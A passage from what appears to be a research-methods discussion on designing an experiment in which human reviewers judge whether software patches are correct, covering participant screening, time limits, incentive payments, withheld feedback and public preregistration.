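Students are easier to recruit than professionals, and they may be adequate for code that neither group knows. About two thirds of Kaufman's participants were professional developers, and the study found no evidence that experience predicted accuracy. Maintainers differ from both groups because they know the project's intended behaviour. The experiment should include some if possible, but testing whether explanations help them more than they help outsiders would require many more judgments. Detecting a 20-point difference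 between two equal groups' interactions takes four times as many judgments as detecting a single 20-point interaction.

A practical test screens participants better than job titles do. The *Helpful or Harmful?* plan excludes anyone who fails both training tasks. It also had to tighten its rules after a pilot participant used a language model installed on their own computer. Any reviewer working online can ask a chatbot whether a patch is correct, so supervised sessions are worth the extra effort.

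A tight time limit would probably make reviewers accept more wrong patches, with less effect on their judgements of correct ones. Kaufman's participants took 123 seconds on average when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 when they wrongly accepted one, but they took about the same time on correct assertions whether or not they judged them correctly. A tight limit would also leave reviewers who have explanations to read less time for the code. In the *Helpful or Harmful?* pilot, 12 of 32 sessions ran into the 20-minute limit, and the researchers extended it to 30. For reviewing, a generous limit is the best default, and a second experiment could vary it.

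Reviewers who are paid a fixed amount earn the most per hour by accepting every patch quickly. Gao and colleagues note that their participants faced no real consequences for accepting a wrong recommendation. Experimenters could pay a bonus and deduct three times as much from it for accepting a wrong patch as for rejecting a correct one. A reviewer would then do best to accept only when at least 75% sure, which is closer to the caution that security work requires. Reviewers should not learn whether their decisions were right until the end of the session, because feedback after each patch would teach them how far to trust the explanations.

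The experimenters should register the plan publicly before they collect data. The plan should name the main comparison, presumably the interaction for full explanations against none. Testing three comparisons with a Bonferroni correction instead would raise the 189 judgments to about 252. The plan should also fix the patch labels, the treatment of "unsure" and the rules for excluding people or patches. Alarcon and colleagues dropped one of their five repairs after seeing the answers, and readers can't tell how much that changed the result. Kaufman's registered predictions about comments turned out to be wrong, and Kaufman noticed the large gap between correct and incorrect assertions only during the analysis. Because the predictions were public, Kaufman could report the gap as an exploratory finding, and readers know to wait for a replication.
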